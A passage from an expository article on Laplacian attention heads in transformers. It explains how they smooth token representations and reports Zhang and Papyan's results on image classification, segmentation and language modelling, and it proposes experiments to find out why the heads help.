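The first sum covers the standard heads, and the second covers the Laplacian heads. N holds the normalized token vectors, and each head has its own A and W. I − A subtracts from each token the average of the tokens it attends to, so a Laplacian head works only with the differences between tokens.

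At first sight, this looks like a way to preserve differences. But W can reverse the sign, and the head then moves each token towards its attention average. Without normalization and with W = −I, the update is

X − (I − A)X = A X

A Laplacian head with *h* = −1 cancels the residual copy and leaves only the average. This multiplies differences by *a* and leaves the shared part unchanged. A standard head with a positive *h* smooths by enlarging the shared part. However large *h* is, one layer cannot reduce the relative difference to less than *a* times its previous value.

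Zhang and Papyan tested the design in supervised image classification, language modelling, and DINO, a method that trains vision models without labels. They averaged results over three or four training runs.

| Task and model | No Laplacian heads | Best mixture | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, ViT-B | 75.1% | 77.0% (all 12) | 77.0% |
| ImageNet accuracy, DINO ViT-S | 72.1% | 73.3% (3 of 6) | 72.9% |
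| ADE20K mIoU, DINO ViT-S | 30.3 | 32.1 (3 of 6) | 30.0 |
| Text loss in bits per byte, 135 million parameters | 0.8775 | 0.8741 (all 6) | 0.8741 |
| Text loss in bits per byte, 477 million parameters | 0.7624 | 0.7570 (all 10) | 0.7570 |
| Text loss in bits per byte, 1.45 billion parameters | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (all 15) | 0.6790 |

The improvement in text loss grew from 0.4% in the smallest language model to 0.9% in the largest, which was trained on 16.7 billion tokens. Both gains are small, but nothing suggests that the benefit disappears at larger sizes within this range.

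### How smoothing can help prediction

Averaging reduces noise when the averaged tokens belong to the same class. Suppose each patch of an image carries a number with mean 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and standard deviation 2. A classifier that uses the sign of one patch's number is wrong 31% of the time. Averaging 16 independent patches from the same image reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the error rate to 2.3%. If half the patches came from a cat and half from a dog, the average would be close to zero and useless for telling them apart.

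Zhang and Papyan cite earlier work on graph networks that separates these two effects, calling the first denoising and the second mixing. The gains Li and colleagues found on Cora are an example of denoising.

Zhang and Papyan examined which differences Laplacian heads removed by dividing the variance of the last-layer vectors in their image classifiers into variance between patches of one image, between images of one class, and between classes. With more Laplacian heads, the share of variance between patches fell sharply and the share between classes grew, which benefits a classifier.

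In text, by contrast, each position has its own target, the next token, though many positions share the same one. In "salt and pepper, knife and fork", the vectors at "salt" and "knife" both have to predict "and". Later positions don't use these vectors after the last layer, so the model can make them alike there without losing anything it needs for that prediction. Doing the same in an early layer would remove the difference between "salt" and "knife" for later positions. In the 1.45-billion-parameter model, Laplacian heads reduced the share of variance among positions with the same next token and increased the share between groups with different next tokens. This was measured near the end of the network, where such smoothing should do the least harm.

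In segmentation, making half the heads Laplacian raised the score by 1.8 points, but making all of them Laplacian eliminated the gain. Scores varied by about one point between training runs. Excessive mixing is a likely reason for the lost gain, since patches in these images often need different labels.

### Whether smoothing caused the gains

Laplacian heads add no parameters, and Zhang and Papyan used the same training recipe for every version. In their main comparison of image classifiers, they used the setting of one regularization method that worked best for the standard model. Extra parameters and better tuning therefore cannot explain the gains, but easier optimization could. Smoothing alone does not predict accuracy, since the most strongly smoothed ImageNet classifiers were not the most accurate.

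The gains from less smoothing and from more smoothing may both be real, because the standard models differed. Tokens in the DeiT models of Nguyen and colleagues were already very similar in the last layers, while those in Zhang and Papyan's ViT-B were not. Reducing smoothing could help a model whose tokens are already very similar, and increasing it could help one whose tokens are not.

Another possibility is that neither change in smoothing was essential. Graph-filter attention, NeuTRENO and Laplacian heads all let a head add or subtract a token's own value vector directly, which a standard head can do only by attending to that token. This freedom could improve a model whether its tokens end up more or less alike. Training a model in which some heads use only the identity matrix I would show how much this freedom contributes.

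A second experiment could restrict the eigenvalues of W in Laplacian heads, as Dovonon and colleagues did for standard attention. Values between −1 and 0 would let these heads smooth, while positive values would make them enlarge differences between tokens. If accuracy improved only with the negative values, smoothing would be the likely cause. If it improved equally with both, something else would have to explain the benefit.
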